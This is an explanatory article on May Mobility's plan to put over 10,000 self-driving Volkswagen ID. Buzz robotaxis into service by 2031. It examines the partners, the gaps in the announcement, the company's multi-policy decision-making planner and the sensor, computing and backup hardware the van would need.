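# May Mobility's plan for a fleet of driverless Volkswagen ID. Buzz robotaxis

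## What May Mobility announced in November 2026

May Mobility is a self-driving technology company in Ann Arbor, Michigan. On 12 November 2026 it announced a plan to put more than 10,000 self-driving Volkswagen ID. Buzz vans into ride-hailing service around the world by 2031. The ID. Buzz is a battery-electric people carrier that Volkswagen makes for the ordinary car market. May Mobility would fit its driving system to the vans, and other companies would buy and maintain them. Passengers would book them through ride-hailing apps like Uber or Lyft.

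May Mobility (2026) presents the fleet as a plan, and its dates are the company's own targets. Engineering work on the van has already started, according to Monika's *ECARX, May Mobility select Volkswagen ID. Buzz for 10,000-vehicle Robotaxi plan* (2026), published by the trade news service Gasgoo. EconoTimes' *May Mobility Targets More Than 10,000 Volkswagen ID. Buzz Robotaxis by 2031* (2026) reports that May expects road tests in the United States to begin in early 2027 and aims to deliver the first production vehicles in 2028.

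The target of 10,000 vans is not precisely defined. Most accounts give the deadline as "by 2031", while a German one, *May Mobility lässt 10.000 ID. Buzz zu Robotaxis umbauen* (2026), gives it as the end of 2031. That could allow up to a year more, which is significant because the first deliveries are not due until 2028. It is also unclear whether May means 10,000 vans in service at one time or 10,000 delivered in total, including any that have crashed or worn out. The target is worldwide, but the United States is the only country with a date so far, and that date is for tests.

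### Robotaxis, Level 4 and driver-out operation

A robotaxi is a vehicle that carries paying passengers while software drives. Many robotaxis also carry a safety operator, a trained person who can take control from the software. Volkswagen and Uber say operators in their own ID. Buzz tests accompany each vehicle, monitor its driving and stand ready to intervene. Driver-out operation begins when a company runs its vehicles on public roads with no safety operator inside.

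Level 4 is the second-highest level on a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5, defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the system drives and the person may look away, but must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set areas and conditions, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state without human help if something goes wrong. Level 5 would remove the limits on area and conditions.

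Monika reports that the ID. Buzz project aims at Level 4 automation. The level describes what engineers intend the system to do, and developers may test a Level 4 vehicle on the road for a long time with a safety operator aboard. The target implies that the vans will eventually run without safety operators, but the reported timetable gives no date for that or for the first paying passenger. "Delivery" in 2028 means that a customer receives a vehicle, which does not mean the public can ride in it yet.

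An "autonomous ride" is a trip that the software drives, whether or not a safety operator is on board. It is easy to mistake for a driver-out ride, which has no safety operator. EconoTimes reports that May cited more than 600,000 commercial autonomous rides and, separately, three driver-out deployments. Stumpf's *The VW ID. Buzz Is Getting A New Job As A Robotaxi* describes the same total as about 600,000 "commercial driverless rides". EconoTimes's figures do not support that wording, because they do not divide the rides into those with a safety operator and those without.

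The distinction also matters commercially. Nordqvist (2026), in *May Mobility agrees $1.4B SPAC deal, bets on asset-light robotaxi model*, points out that a supervised service can earn a company experience and customer feedback, but differs from a driverless service in its labour needs and regulatory standing. A robotaxi with a safety operator still has a worker in every vehicle, so a supervised fleet of 10,000 vans would be a very different business from a driverless fleet of the same size.

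### The companies involved

Edwin Olson founded May Mobility and is its chief executive. In *Transformative AVs for Cities + Fleets*, his slides for a 2024 White House session, Olson (2024) described a company that worked with cities to improve public transit and sold long-term service contracts to businesses and governments. Ride-hailing was not central to its business at first. Olson also expected May to license its software at a later stage.

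By September 2026, when Nordqvist described the business, May's US commercial services were driverless in Grand Rapids and Eden Prairie, and it also had a service with Lyft in Atlanta. May also has deployments in Japan. Under its present model, which it calls "Autonomy-as-a-Service", May supplies the driving technology and operates the autonomous service, while a fleet partner manages the vehicles, their parking and charging depots, and routine maintenance.

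May Mobility announced the van plan two months after it agreed to go public. KSL's *May Mobility to list on Nasdaq via $1.4 billion SPAC deal* names the merger partner as ACP Holdings Acquisition, a "blank-check" firm, which is a listed shell company that raises money to merge with a private business. Nordqvist reports that both companies' boards had approved the merger and that May Mobility expected to complete it by the end of 2026, but shareholders, regulators and Nasdaq still had to clear it.

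ECARX, which supplies computers and software for cars, is the engineering partner. It is responsible for integrating May's autonomous driving kit, the package of self-driving hardware and software, with the ID. Buzz. In its third-quarter results, ECARX (2026) calls itself a "global automotive intelligence company" and gives a London dateline. Its shares trade on Nasdaq. The supplier directory attached to Gasgoo's *Based on Volkswagen ID.Buzz, ECARX, May Mobility Advance Robotaxi Partnership* (2026) lists the company in Wuhan, China. The location matters because the United States restricts vehicle software and hardware with links to China.

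ECARX and May Mobility signed a framework agreement in May 2026. Framework agreements set out what companies intend to do together and leave the binding details to later contracts. According to EconoTimes, ECARX said that the scope and details were subject to definitive agreements and that deployment was subject to a decision by regulators. Gasgoo now describes the partnership as entering a "substantive phase", which is partly justified because the two companies have settled on a vehicle and ECARX is providing engineering services. But neither Gasgoo nor EconoTimes reports that the partners have signed the definitive agreements, and some terms will remain open until they do.

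The role of the third company, Charlton Intelligence.ai, is the least clear. Monika reports that it is working with ECARX on supply-chain coordination, as part of an effort that May hopes will cut the all-in cost of a vehicle by at least half. EconoTimes also mentions the supply-chain work, but adds that Charlton joined to help with deployment and that May did not specify its role. The two accounts are compatible, but Charlton's job could range from finding cheaper parts to placing finished vans with fleets.

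The title of May Mobility's announcement mentions "Global Robotaxi Platforms" without naming them. Stumpf writes that these are "presumably" Uber, Lyft and similar ride-hailing services. That is a reasonable guess, because an earlier May Mobility release about its software listed Uber, Lyft and Grab, a ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, among its partners. The release also listed the carmaker Toyota and the Japanese telecommunications group NTT.

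Uber (2025) announced in May 2025 that May Mobility aimed to put thousands of vehicles on Uber's platform over the next few years, beginning in Arlington, Texas. That was a year and a half before May Mobility chose the ID. Buzz, and it is unclear whether those vehicles count towards the 10,000. Talks about Europe are at an earlier stage. *CaoCao and May Mobility target Europe in robotaxi partnership* (Vimal, 2026) describes an arrangement with CaoCao, a Chinese ride-hailing company, to explore whether the two could introduce robotaxis on a large scale outside China, starting in Europe.

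*May Mobility launches ride-hail API* (Awan, 2025) describes an interface that lets a ride-hailing platform's software exchange information with May's fleet. Passengers can request a pick-up or drop-off anywhere, as in an ordinary ride-hailing trip, and the vehicle chooses the best place to stop. Such an interface spares May from building a new connection for each app, but it does not require any app to offer the vans.

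### Volkswagen's part in the plan

Volkswagen makes the van, but its role beyond that is hard to establish. May Mobility made the announcement. The closest evidence of a formal link is an ECARX statement, reported by Gasgoo, that ECARX and May are developing the robotaxis on Volkswagen Group of America's ID. Buzz platform. MOIA (2025) describes Volkswagen Group of America as a wholly owned subsidiary of the German parent, Volkswagen AG, that houses its US operations.

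This is thin evidence of a partnership with Volkswagen. Gasgoo describes ECARX and May as the developers and mentions Volkswagen Group of America only as the company whose platform they use. Monika likewise writes that ECARX and May "selected" the ID. Buzz, partly for its cabin space and ease of entry and exit. They could have done that without Volkswagen's agreement.

No Volkswagen statement about the plan, and no supply contract between Volkswagen and May, was publicly known by early December 2026. The coverage of the plan quotes nobody from Volkswagen. A contract may still exist, since companies can keep supply terms private. But Volkswagen has spoken publicly about its own ID. Buzz robotaxi projects. It announced its partnership with Uber jointly with that company in April 2025. A year later, Volkswagen Group's *MOIA America to deploy autonomous ID. Buzz vehicles on the Uber platform*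 quoted Sascha Meyer, the chief commercial officer of its self-driving business, on the service that its subsidiary MOIA is preparing in Los Angeles.

In June 2026, ECARX (2026) announced that Volkswagen Brazil had given it an award for connectivity. The award shows that the two companies have a supplier relationship in Brazil, but it has no direct bearing on whether Volkswagen will sell vans to May's fleet partners. On the public evidence, Volkswagen has not committed to supplying the van May has chosen.

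May's dates are easier to believe if Volkswagen has joined the project, because it could then set aside production for May and help May's computer control the steering and brakes. If May is only buying finished vans, it has to take what is on sale, in the numbers and at the times that suit Volkswagen.

### What May did not disclose

EconoTimes reports that May expects to share more about the vehicles, testing and deployment later. In November, the company left out most of the information an outsider would need to judge the target.

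The largest omission is a firm order, which would commit a buyer to pay for a stated number of vans and give Volkswagen a reason to plan their production. None of the accounts of the announcement mentions an order of any size or names the buyers. May's fleet partners usually fund the vehicles, according to EconoTimes, which draws on reporting by Axios in September. If the same arrangement applies to the ID. Buzz, the figure of 10,000 is largely a forecast of what other companies will choose to buy, and May cannot meet it simply by spending more of its own money.

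May did not give a price for a van with its driving kit installed. The price is difficult to estimate from May's target of halving the all-in cost of its current vehicle, because the company has not published how it calculates that cost. It also did not list the cities where the vans would operate. This makes the plan difficult to evaluate, because the city affects which local rules apply, what weather and roads the system must handle, and how many rides May can expect to sell per van each day.

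May has not said how many vehicles it operates today, as Stumpf points out. The figures it released with the plan cover rides, miles and driver-out deployments, but a small fleet can provide as many rides over many years as a larger one does over a few. Outsiders therefore can't work out how many times larger than the present fleet 10,000 vans would be.

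## How May Mobility's software decides how to drive

May Mobility's software decides how to drive using a method called multi-policy decision making (MPDM). A policy is a strategy, such as keeping to the lane or yielding at a junction, that sets out what the vehicle should do in each situation. Several times a second, the software simulates the next few seconds of traffic under each available policy, scores the outcomes and carries out the policy that scored best.

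Edwin Olson, May's chief executive, developed the method with colleagues at the University of Michigan. Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues introduced it in *MPDM* in 2015, and two further papers added a way of predicting what other drivers will do. Those papers describe the algorithm in detail. May's current software is proprietary, and outsiders know it mainly from a white paper, a press release and Olson's remarks. The published tests used the university's software rather than the company software that the ID. Buzz vans would run.

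### One planning cycle, step by step

Each cycle begins with an estimate of the surrounding traffic. In *Multipolicy Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving via Changepoint-based Behavior Prediction* (2017), Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, to track every vehicle within 50 metres and estimate its position and speed. A stored map supplied the lanes. The planner cannot correct this estimate, so a car that the sensors miss appears in none of the simulations. The 2017 version also made no allowance for vehicles hidden behind other objects.

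The software then estimates which policy each nearby driver is following. It keeps the last 30 seconds of each car's movements and looks for changepoints, the moments when the driver seems to have switched policy, for example from following a lane to changing lanes. It simulates how the car would have moved since the latest changepoint under each policy on its list, and compares each simulation with the car's actual path. Policies that fit the path more closely get a higher probability. A car approaching a junction might be rated 70% likely to go straight on, 20% likely to turn right and 10% likely to yield.

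From those probabilities, the software generates likely combinations of what the surrounding vehicles will do, such as the car in front going straight while the one on the left yields. It discards policies that make no sense for its own vehicle at that moment, such as a right lane change from the rightmost lane, then simulates each combination once with each remaining policy. The Michigan simulations covered the next 10 seconds in quarter-second steps.

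The simulations were also "closed-loop", meaning the simulated cars react to one another. Suppose a van needs to move into a lane where another car is coming up from behind. If the software assumed the other car would hold its speed, it would rule out the lane change. In a closed-loop simulation, the other car slows a little to make room, as most drivers would, and the lane change becomes possible.

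The software scores each simulated journey with a weighted sum of several measures. Typical ones are progress towards the destination, the smallest distance to an obstacle, and how sharply the vehicle turns, a proxy for passenger comfort. Engineers tune the weights by hand. The software rescales every measure to between 0 and 1 so that it can add quantities with different units, and it ignores any measure that barely differs between the simulations.

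The measures in the 2017 driving test covered progress, staying near the right-hand lane, abrupt steering and dead-end lanes, but not distance to other cars. Safety came from the collision avoidance built into each policy.

The vehicle follows the winning policy while the next cycle runs. In the Michigan car, the current policy adjusted the steering and speed 30 to 50 times a second, but the software chose between policies only about once a second. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged that this was too slow for emergencies, which is why every policy had to be safe to run on its own. May Mobility's white paper *Autonomy at Scale* (2023) describes a faster version, which chooses among six to twelve policies five times a second and runs hundreds of simulations for each decision.

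### The decision rule and a worked example

Galceran and colleagues choose the policy with the best average score, weighting each simulated future by its probability:

π* = argmax over π of Σₛ p(s) × r(π, s)

Here π is a policy that the vehicle could follow, and s is one combination of policies for the other vehicles. Its probability is p(s), and r(π, s) is the score when the vehicle follows π and the others follow s. The sum runs over all the simulated combinations, and π* is the policy with the largest sum. The software calculates p(s) by multiplying the probabilities for the individual drivers, which treats their choices as independent. This is only roughly right, because a changing traffic light affects several drivers at once.

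A left turn across oncoming traffic is a simple example. The numbers here are invented, and the van chooses the action with the lower average penalty. Going has a penalty of 0 if the oncoming car yields and 100 if it does not. Waiting has a penalty of 5 either way, for the delay. If there is a 90% chance that the car will yield, the average penalty for going is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the van waits. A moment later the oncoming car has slowed and the estimate has risen to 97%. The average penalty for going is now 3, so the van goes, as it would at any estimate above 95%.

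An inaccurate probability can lead to the wrong decision. If the software puts the chance of yielding at 97% but drivers in that position yield only 90% of the time, the van will turn when it should wait. The decision also depends on the weights. If a failure to yield had a weight of 1,000 instead of 100, the estimated chance of yielding would have to exceed 99.5% before the van turned.

May describes a stricter rule in its white paper. The software rejects any policy that leads to a collision or a close call in a plausible simulated future, then picks the remaining policy that makes the most comfortable progress. With this rule, the van in the example would probably still wait at 97%, because a 3% chance that the other car keeps coming is hard to call implausible. Galceran and colleagues preferred averages because planning only for the worst case can easily make a vehicle overcautious.

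The stricter rule depends on what counts as plausible. May considers a movement plausible if it is physically possible and consistent with what the road user has done over the past few seconds. Interpreting this definition broadly would leave the van stuck at busy junctions, while interpreting it narrowly would allow the risks that the rule should exclude.

The stricter rule also works only if the simulations include the dangerous future. Suppose the software ran 30 simulations for each of ten policies and picked the other car's behaviour at random according to its probability. A behaviour with a 3% probability would then be missing from all 30 simulations of a given policy in about 40% of decisions. The software decides again five times a second, so it is unlikely to keep missing that behaviour, but the van may have started to turn before a simulation includes it. May Mobility writes that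 its software considers high-risk actions even when they are improbable. The company does not explain how the software selects them.

### Why whole policies need less computation

Engineers can describe driving as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of making a series of decisions without knowing the full state of the world. In traffic, the hidden part is mainly what other drivers intend. Solving a POMDP exactly isn't feasible for a real road, and Cunningham and colleagues noted that even approximate general-purpose methods took hours on far smaller problems.

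There are too many possible action sequences to check them all. A 10-second simulation in quarter-second steps has 40 steps. If the vehicle could only brake, hold its speed or accelerate at each step, there would be 3⁴⁰ sequences, or about 12 billion billion, before counting what other cars might do. If the software chooses among three policies instead, it has only three options. Each policy sets the braking and steering at every step by reacting to the simulated traffic, so the software never has to search for a sequence of individual actions.

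Cunningham and colleagues varied the number of policies from 1 to 20 and found that computing time rose in proportion. Other cars are more of a problem because the possible combinations of their policies multiply. If each of four nearby cars might follow any of three policies, there are 81 combinations, and a fifth car raises the number to 243. Galceran and colleagues could simulate every combination with four vehicles, but only a selection in heavier traffic.

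Because of this shortcut, the vehicle can only choose from its list of policies. If a fallen tree blocks the street and the sensible response is to back into a driveway, a planner with no reversing policy will pick the least bad policy it has, which is probably to stop and stay there.

The same limit applies to predictions about other people. Someone driving the wrong way down a street fits none of the policies, because engineers wrote them to describe drivers who follow the rules. Galceran and colleagues added a test that flags a vehicle when no policy fits its past movements well, or when the best-fitting policy keeps changing. The software then simulates that vehicle using only its current motion and the obstacles around it. The researchers had not yet programmed their car to respond more cautiously, for instance by slowing down.

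In the original method, each vehicle keeps its assigned policy for the whole simulation, apart from built-in transitions such as returning to lane-keeping after a lane change. The planner can therefore compare overtaking a lorry now with staying behind it, but it cannot simulate staying behind for four seconds and then overtaking. The vehicle may still overtake four seconds later if a new planning cycle favours it.

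### What the Michigan experiments found

Cunningham and colleagues tested the method on a Ford Fusion with four lidar units, on a closed track. In 14 runs, the car came up behind a slower, human-driven car, moved left and passed it. The software chose among three policies and assumed that the other car would stay in its lane, which it did. The runs show that the planner can work in real time on a real car, but they are weak evidence of how well it makes decisions under uncertainty, because they involved hardly any.

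A more informative check compared the simulations from the same runs with what the cars then did. The typical error in either car's position stayed below about 2.5 metres over the first five seconds of the 10-second simulation, the only part for which errors were published. Some of the error was there from the start, because the traffic had moved while the computer was working. Some came from a mismatch between the simulated car and the real car's speed control. Engineers will therefore have to fit the simulation to the ID. Buzz, which may brake and accelerate differently from May's current vehicles.

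In a simulated merge, when the planner took other drivers' reactions into account, the car pulled into a small gap and the car behind slowed to make room. When the researchers switched those reactions off, the car waited for two others to pass. But the other cars in this test followed the same driver model, with the same settings, as the planner's own simulations, so the prediction was bound to come true. A real driver might speed up to close the gap. Cunningham and colleagues say the merging policy would still brake to avoid a collision.

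The 2017 paper tested whether the software could recognise what other drivers were doing. Galceran and colleagues took 67 vehicle tracks from about three and a half hours of recordings: 18 of cars following a lane, 20 of lane changes and 29 from a four-way stop. Once the software had seen half of a manoeuvre, it identified the driver's policy with more than 85% accuracy. It did poorly when it had seen less than 30%, which is a drawback because a planner has the most room to respond early in a manoeuvre.

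The test for unusual behaviour correctly flagged two bicycles and a bus making a wide turn, and it did not flag three ordinary cars. Six cases are far too few to estimate how often it would raise a false alarm or miss a dangerous driver.

The researchers tested the complete system in only one scenario, both in simulation and on the real car. Two other vehicles shared a three-lane road with the test car, and one of them changed lanes twice. When that vehicle began to leave the middle lane, the test car moved into that lane and overtook both vehicles. The real-car test was an advance on a 2015 version of the work, in which Galceran and colleagues had tested the full system only in simulation. The researchers judged the car's decisions reasonable and wrote that a proper comparison with human drivers would need much larger tests in real traffic.

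They also measured how many simulations the software could safely skip, treating its decision after simulating every combination as correct. Simulating only the most likely combination led to a different decision 3% of the time. Also simulating combinations that were nearly as likely removed the disagreements, while two methods that capped the number of combinations each led to a different decision 6% of the time. So, at least in this simple scenario, it is better to use extra computing time when the top combinations are almost equally likely than to spread it evenly.

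None of these driving tests involved pedestrians, who account for much of the difficulty of driving in a city. Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues extended the method to robots that move among pedestrians in a later chapter, also titled *MPDM*.

### Later research built on MPDM

Researchers building on MPDM have mostly kept its central idea and worked on its weaknesses. *Efficient Uncertainty-aware Decision-making for Automated Driving Using Guided Branching* (2020) argues that keeping one policy for a whole simulation makes the vehicle's plans short-sighted. In its example, a vehicle cannot choose a left lane change until it has passed the car blocking its way. Its method lets the vehicle switch policy partway through a simulation. This brings back some of the computing problem, because with three policies and a fresh choice every two seconds, a 10-second simulation has 243 possible sequences.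 The method therefore uses knowledge about driving to explore only the promising ones.

Olson, May's chief executive, worked on the same weakness. In 2022, he and Haggenmiller combined MPDM with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that samples possible sequences and spends more effort on those that look good. They described the method in *Monte-Carlo Policy-Tree Decision Making*. Neither the 2023 white paper nor the 2026 press release mentions switching policies within a simulation, so it is unclear whether May's vehicles can do it.

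Other work, summarised in *MARC* (2023), has changed how the method predicts traffic. *EPSILON* (2021) used more advanced driver models to make the behaviour safer and more human-like, and its developers tested it in real driving. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) replaced hand-written predictions with deep learning. *MARC* also criticises multi-policy planners for seeking one policy that is best across all the simulated scenarios, with no guarantee that successive choices will be consistent. It proposes preparing a fallback in case the traffic develops differently.

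*Freeway Merging in Congested Traffic based on Multipolicy Decision Making* (2017) drops the simulations and instead scores each policy with a learned estimate of how well things will go from the current situation. This saves computing time, but leaves engineers no simulated futures to inspect after a bad decision. *Safe Trajectory Generation for Complex Urban Environments Using Spatio-temporal Semantic Corridor* (2019) keeps the simulated futures and also uses them as starting points for calculating a smooth, safe path.

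This research suggests that MPDM is a sound basis for a planner. It also confirms that the original version had defects, and May's customers mostly have to trust that the company has dealt with them.

### The architecture May launched in 2026

On 20 May 2026 the company announced its fifth-generation driving system. May Mobility (2026) says it combines deep learning, a world model and the multi-policy planner, all running on the vehicle. Deep learning trains large neural networks on examples, in this case driving data. A world model is software that predicts how a scene will change. May's is supposed to capture physics, the rules of the road and "driving culture".

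The neural networks supply some of the candidate driving strategies, alongside others that the company calls "proven". The world model simulates the outcome of each, including how road users would affect one another. The planner then rejects any action that fails its safety limits and chooses from the rest. This is still MPDM, with a longer list of policies and a new simulator. The learned strategies could help with the method's oldest problem, since a network may propose a reasonable manoeuvre that no engineer thought to write down.

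May's world model runs in the vehicle during the trip and predicts the next few seconds. Other companies use the term "world model" for something else. Waymo, a rival robotaxi company, has one that generates realistic scenes for simulation, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Its engineers can change these scenes with written prompts (Waymo, 2026).

May says its software runs hundreds of simulations every 200 milliseconds, each reaching up to 10 seconds ahead. These figures are mostly not new. In 2023 the white paper already described hundreds of simulations five times a second, and in 2015 the Michigan car already looked 10 seconds ahead.

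The software runs simulations much faster than it did in the university work. In 2017, a simulation took a median of 270 milliseconds and the computer ran four at a time, or about 15 a second. During a demonstration ride in April 2024, Olson told Tech Brew (2024) that the vehicle ran thousands a second.

In his article on the ID. Buzz plan, Stumpf repeats the claim that the vans will see "up to 10 seconds into the future", but qualifies it with "kind of". Ten seconds is the length of the longest simulation, not how far ahead the predictions are reliable. At 50 kilometres an hour, a van covers about 140 metres in that time. The 2017 car tracked other vehicles only within 50 metres, so its simulation of the road beyond that included only vehicles it had already seen nearby. May's sensors might reach further, but other drivers' choices still become harder to predict with every second.

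A long simulation can still be useful because it lets the software detect that a lane will soon end, or that a gap will close before the van can use it. The software starts a new simulation after a fifth of a second, so it can correct many errors in the later part of a simulation before they affect the driving.

Olson also presents the onboard simulations as a kind of learning. Olson's slides contrast a driving model trained in a data centre, which is "only as good as the original training set", with one that gets relevant training data on the car. In the published algorithm, however, the car compares its simulations and makes a choice, but carries nothing it works out at one junction over to the next. If May's software does keep something, the company has described it only in general terms.

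May gave no test results with the launch. It reported smoother rides and more confident driving in complex surroundings, but no collision rate or measured comparison with the previous generation. Its most important claim for a worldwide fleet is that the system can handle new cities and unfamiliar situations without vast amounts of data. For now, the only support for that claim is the company's description and its vehicles' performance on public roads.

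### MPDM and end-to-end driving

The main alternative is an end-to-end system, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into a path or driving commands. May's white paper groups these systems with hand-written rules because in both cases developers fix the vehicle's responses before it encounters the situation. Olson makes the same point in the 2026 release, saying "Driving by memorization is bad".

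This is only partly fair. A trained network calculates a response to each scene rather than looking up a stored scene and repeating the matching response, and it can do well in unfamiliar places if they resemble its training data in relevant ways. MPDM also relies on choices that engineers make in advance, including the policies, the scoring weights and the model of human behaviour. The white paper's claim that MPDM can handle any situation "for which it can model human behavior" includes a significant condition.

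Better evidence supports a different worry, that an end-to-end system's small errors can build up. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares three such systems. They performed similarly on recorded drives, where a mistake has no effect on the scenes that follow. In a closed-loop simulation, where each action changes the next scene, the prediction errors of one system, UniAD, grew significantly as it predicted further ahead. Planning more often did not necessarily solve the problem. The proposed remedy includes a second model that estimates the consequences of the network's actions, assessing factors such as collisions and speed separately.

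May's other complaint is about cost. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1, a driving model, on 80,000 hours of selected data, probably chosen from more than a million hours. That supports May's argument. But KE:SAI also released a small end-to-end model that uses only cameras and trains in under a day on one machine with eight processors. It scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and its successor in AlpaSim, a driving simulator. A simulator score doesn't show that the model can carry passengers without a safety operator, but it makes it harder to argue that end-to-end driving always needs enormous models and datasets.

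The best argument for end-to-end driving is that a network working from camera images can learn to use signals that May's planner may not receive. The planner receives the positions and speeds of nearby people and vehicles, which may not show that a driver is waving a pedestrian across or that a cyclist has glanced over a shoulder. The network can learn such signals without an engineer defining them. It also doesn't require anyone to write a list of policies, and its developers can improve it by adding examples of situations it handles badly.

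MPDM has the advantage when something goes wrong, because an engineer can see which policy the software chose, which ones it rejected and which simulated futures counted against them. This record would be valuable to a crash investigator, and May emphasizes it. The advantage is slightly weaker in the fifth-generation system, because when a learned strategy wins, the simulations show why it beat the others but not why the network proposed it. Competitors are also working on explainability. *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* (Daws, 2026) reports on a system that lets self-driving cars explain their decisions as they make them. It is hard to make sure that any such explanation gives the real cause of a decision and not just a believable one.

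The two approaches are becoming more alike. May has added neural networks to its planner, which compares strategies, and some researchers are now adding similar comparisons to systems built on neural networks. *ReSim* (2025) describes a world model, trained on large amounts of driving video, that can estimate how well several candidate driving policies would perform and select among them. Selecting among the policies worked significantly better than using any one alone, because each was good in different situations. That is encouraging for May's idea of testing several strategies before acting. It also means that a competitor with a good end-to-end network can adopt the same idea. May's advantage would then depend on how accurately its simulator predicts what people on the road will do.

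## The sensors, computer and controls the van will need

An ordinary ID. Buzz already has some of the equipment that a computer needs to drive it. Volkswagen's driver-assistance system, IQ.Drive, can steer, brake and accelerate while a driver supervises, and *Volkswagen ID. Buzz gains a new rear view camera system* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the 2027 model gets the latest version. But Volkswagen designed that system for a van with a driver, who can look out of the window if a camera fails and turn the wheel by hand if the power steering fails. A Level 4 van has to handle the same failures without a driver, so it needs better sensors, a far more powerful computer and a second way to steer and brake.

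### What the sensors do

A self-driving van usually carries several kinds of sensor because they have different weaknesses. Cameras pick up colour, so they can distinguish a red light from a green one, but they struggle with darkness, low sun and dirt on the lens. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, even in fog, but its coarse resolution means it can fail to distinguish a person from the parked car beside them. Lidar gives a precise three-dimensional outline by day or night, although heavy rain, fog and spray weaken it.

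An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures the van's acceleration and rotation. It lets the software estimate the van's position where satellite signals fail, such as in a tunnel, but the error in that estimate grows quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the estimated position out by ½ × 0.05 × 10² = 2.5 metres after ten seconds, and by 90 metres after a minute. The software therefore has to keep correcting the estimate against landmarks that the cameras and lidar detect.

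If one sensor fails, others that cover the same area can fill in for a while. A van that loses one of several side cameras might safely finish its trip at a lower speed, while one that loses all its forward lidar should probably pull over. Undetected failures are more dangerous. For example, a camera that freezes on a picture of an empty road still sends a normal-looking image. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking that each image is new and comparing data from different sensors.

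### The computer and the control interface

The central computer combines the sensor data into one estimate of the van's surroundings, runs May's neural networks and simulations, and sends driving commands. It has to work for years despite vibration, freezing temperatures and excessive heat.

A rival project gives an idea of the hardware involved. Kakao Mobility, a South Korean transport company, plans to install a control unit with two Nvidia Thor processors in Kia's PV5 van, and a separate Nvidia safety platform will monitor the system as it runs (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). Monitoring is essential because a crashed computer cannot report its own failure. A separate system has to detect that the commands have stopped and hand over to a backup, which only needs to bring the van to a safe stop.

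The computer sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor through a vehicle control interface. It might request a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and the vehicle's electronics then calculate how hard to apply the brakes. The same driving software can therefore work with different braking systems.

Parking requires the driving system and the vehicle to exchange messages. The patent *Vehicle and method of controlling vehicle* describes a driving system that waits until the vehicle is stationary before sending a command to immobilise it. The system holds its acceleration command at a preset value until it receives a status code, then sets the command to zero. If it released the brakes before the wheels had locked, the vehicle could roll while passengers were getting out.

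### Stopping safely after a failure

Steering and braking by computer depend on electricity, so a van with no driver needs a backup power supply. The patent *Vehicle and power supply system of vehicle* describes one possible design. If the main supply fails, a secondary supply keeps the brakes, steering and immobilisation system working for a limited time, and also powers the control interface. The driving system has its own redundant supply. Limiting the backup to essential systems, and leaving out others such as air conditioning, helps a small battery last longer. The patent does not show what Toyota or Volkswagen has put in a particular vehicle.

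The backup does not have to last long. A van travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, stops in about seven seconds and 48 metres. Finding a place to pull over may take half a minute or more. That extra time matters because a van that stops in a fast lane has not reached a safe state.

The steering and brakes need backups too. A second brake controller must be able to slow the van if the main one fails, and a spare steering motor, or a second set of windings in the same motor, can keep the van under control if the first fails. A backup is much less useful if a single fault can disable both it and the main system. For example, two brake controllers on the same power cable will both stop working if the cable breaks.

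Rare faults become routine in a large fleet. If 10,000 vans each ran ten hours a day, a fault that occurred once every 100,000 hours would affect about one van a day. May could test a handful of vans for a year without seeing it.

### May's current vehicle, the Toyota Sienna

May's current vehicle is the Sienna Autono-MaaS, a version of the Sienna minivan that Toyota prepared for self-driving systems. "MaaS" stands for mobility as a service. Toyota (2022) said that it builds the vans in Indiana, then modifies them in Michigan by adding a vehicle control interface that works with other companies' driving kits. According to DBusiness' *Toyota Announces Modified Autonomous Siennas Produced in Michigan*, workers strip the vans down completely and rebuild them with special wiring. Toyota began delivering the vans to May in autumn 2021.

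May then adds its own kit of lidar, radar, cameras, and computing and control modules, according to Mass Transit's *May Mobility launches public road testing of natively automated vehicle*. Toyota's interface lets the kit operate the steering, brakes and acceleration, as Auto Futures' *May Mobility Tests Toyota Sienna Equipped With Next Gen Autonomous Driving Kit* describes.

EV Magazine (2023) counted 18 sensors on the Sienna: five lidar units, five radars and eight cameras. May has since launched its fifth-generation system, so the number may now differ. Formacar gives a total of 27 for Volkswagen's own self-driving ID. Buzz. These totals don't show which vehicle detects its surroundings better, because coverage depends on where the sensors sit and on their range.

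The Toyota Sienna remains important to May Mobility, which names it in instructions for Texas police as the vehicle for its Arlington service from 2026. Toyota had a reason to help May beyond selling vans, since it invested US$50 million in the company in 2019, according to EV Magazine. Volkswagen has no known stake in May and is developing a competing robotaxi.

### What May must redo for the ID. Buzz

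The control interface is probably the hardest part to replace. Volkswagen could supply one, as Toyota did. *Autonomous mobility partnership to deploy ID. Buzz fleet in US public transit* (Awan, 2026) describes the "autonomous-ready" ID. Buzz vehicles that Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA already offers, but there is no public evidence that May will get that version. Without it, May and ECARX would have to add their own connections to the production van's steering and brakes, as well as any missing backups. That would be slower and riskier, especially if Volkswagen did not share the details of its electronics.

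The sensors need new positions because the ID. Buzz has a taller, more upright body than the Sienna. If engineers put a lidar 20 centimetres above the middle of a flat roof 1.9 metres high and 2 metres wide, the edge of the roof would hide the ground for about 9.5 metres on either side of the van. The lidar could not detect a small child close to the door, so the van would also need sensors lower down or at the edges of the roof.

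Engineers then have to calibrate the sensors by measuring exactly where each one points. An error of one degree shifts the measured position of an object 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres, enough to place a cyclist in the wrong part of a lane. Workers must be able to calibrate thousands of vans quickly and accurately, and to do it again after a repair or a minor collision.

May must also adjust its simulations for the ID. Buzz, which is heavier than the Sienna and has a different drivetrain. Volkswagen's yearly updates could include a new brake controller or driver-assistance system that might change how the van responds, so May would have to check each update before fitting its kit to the new vans.

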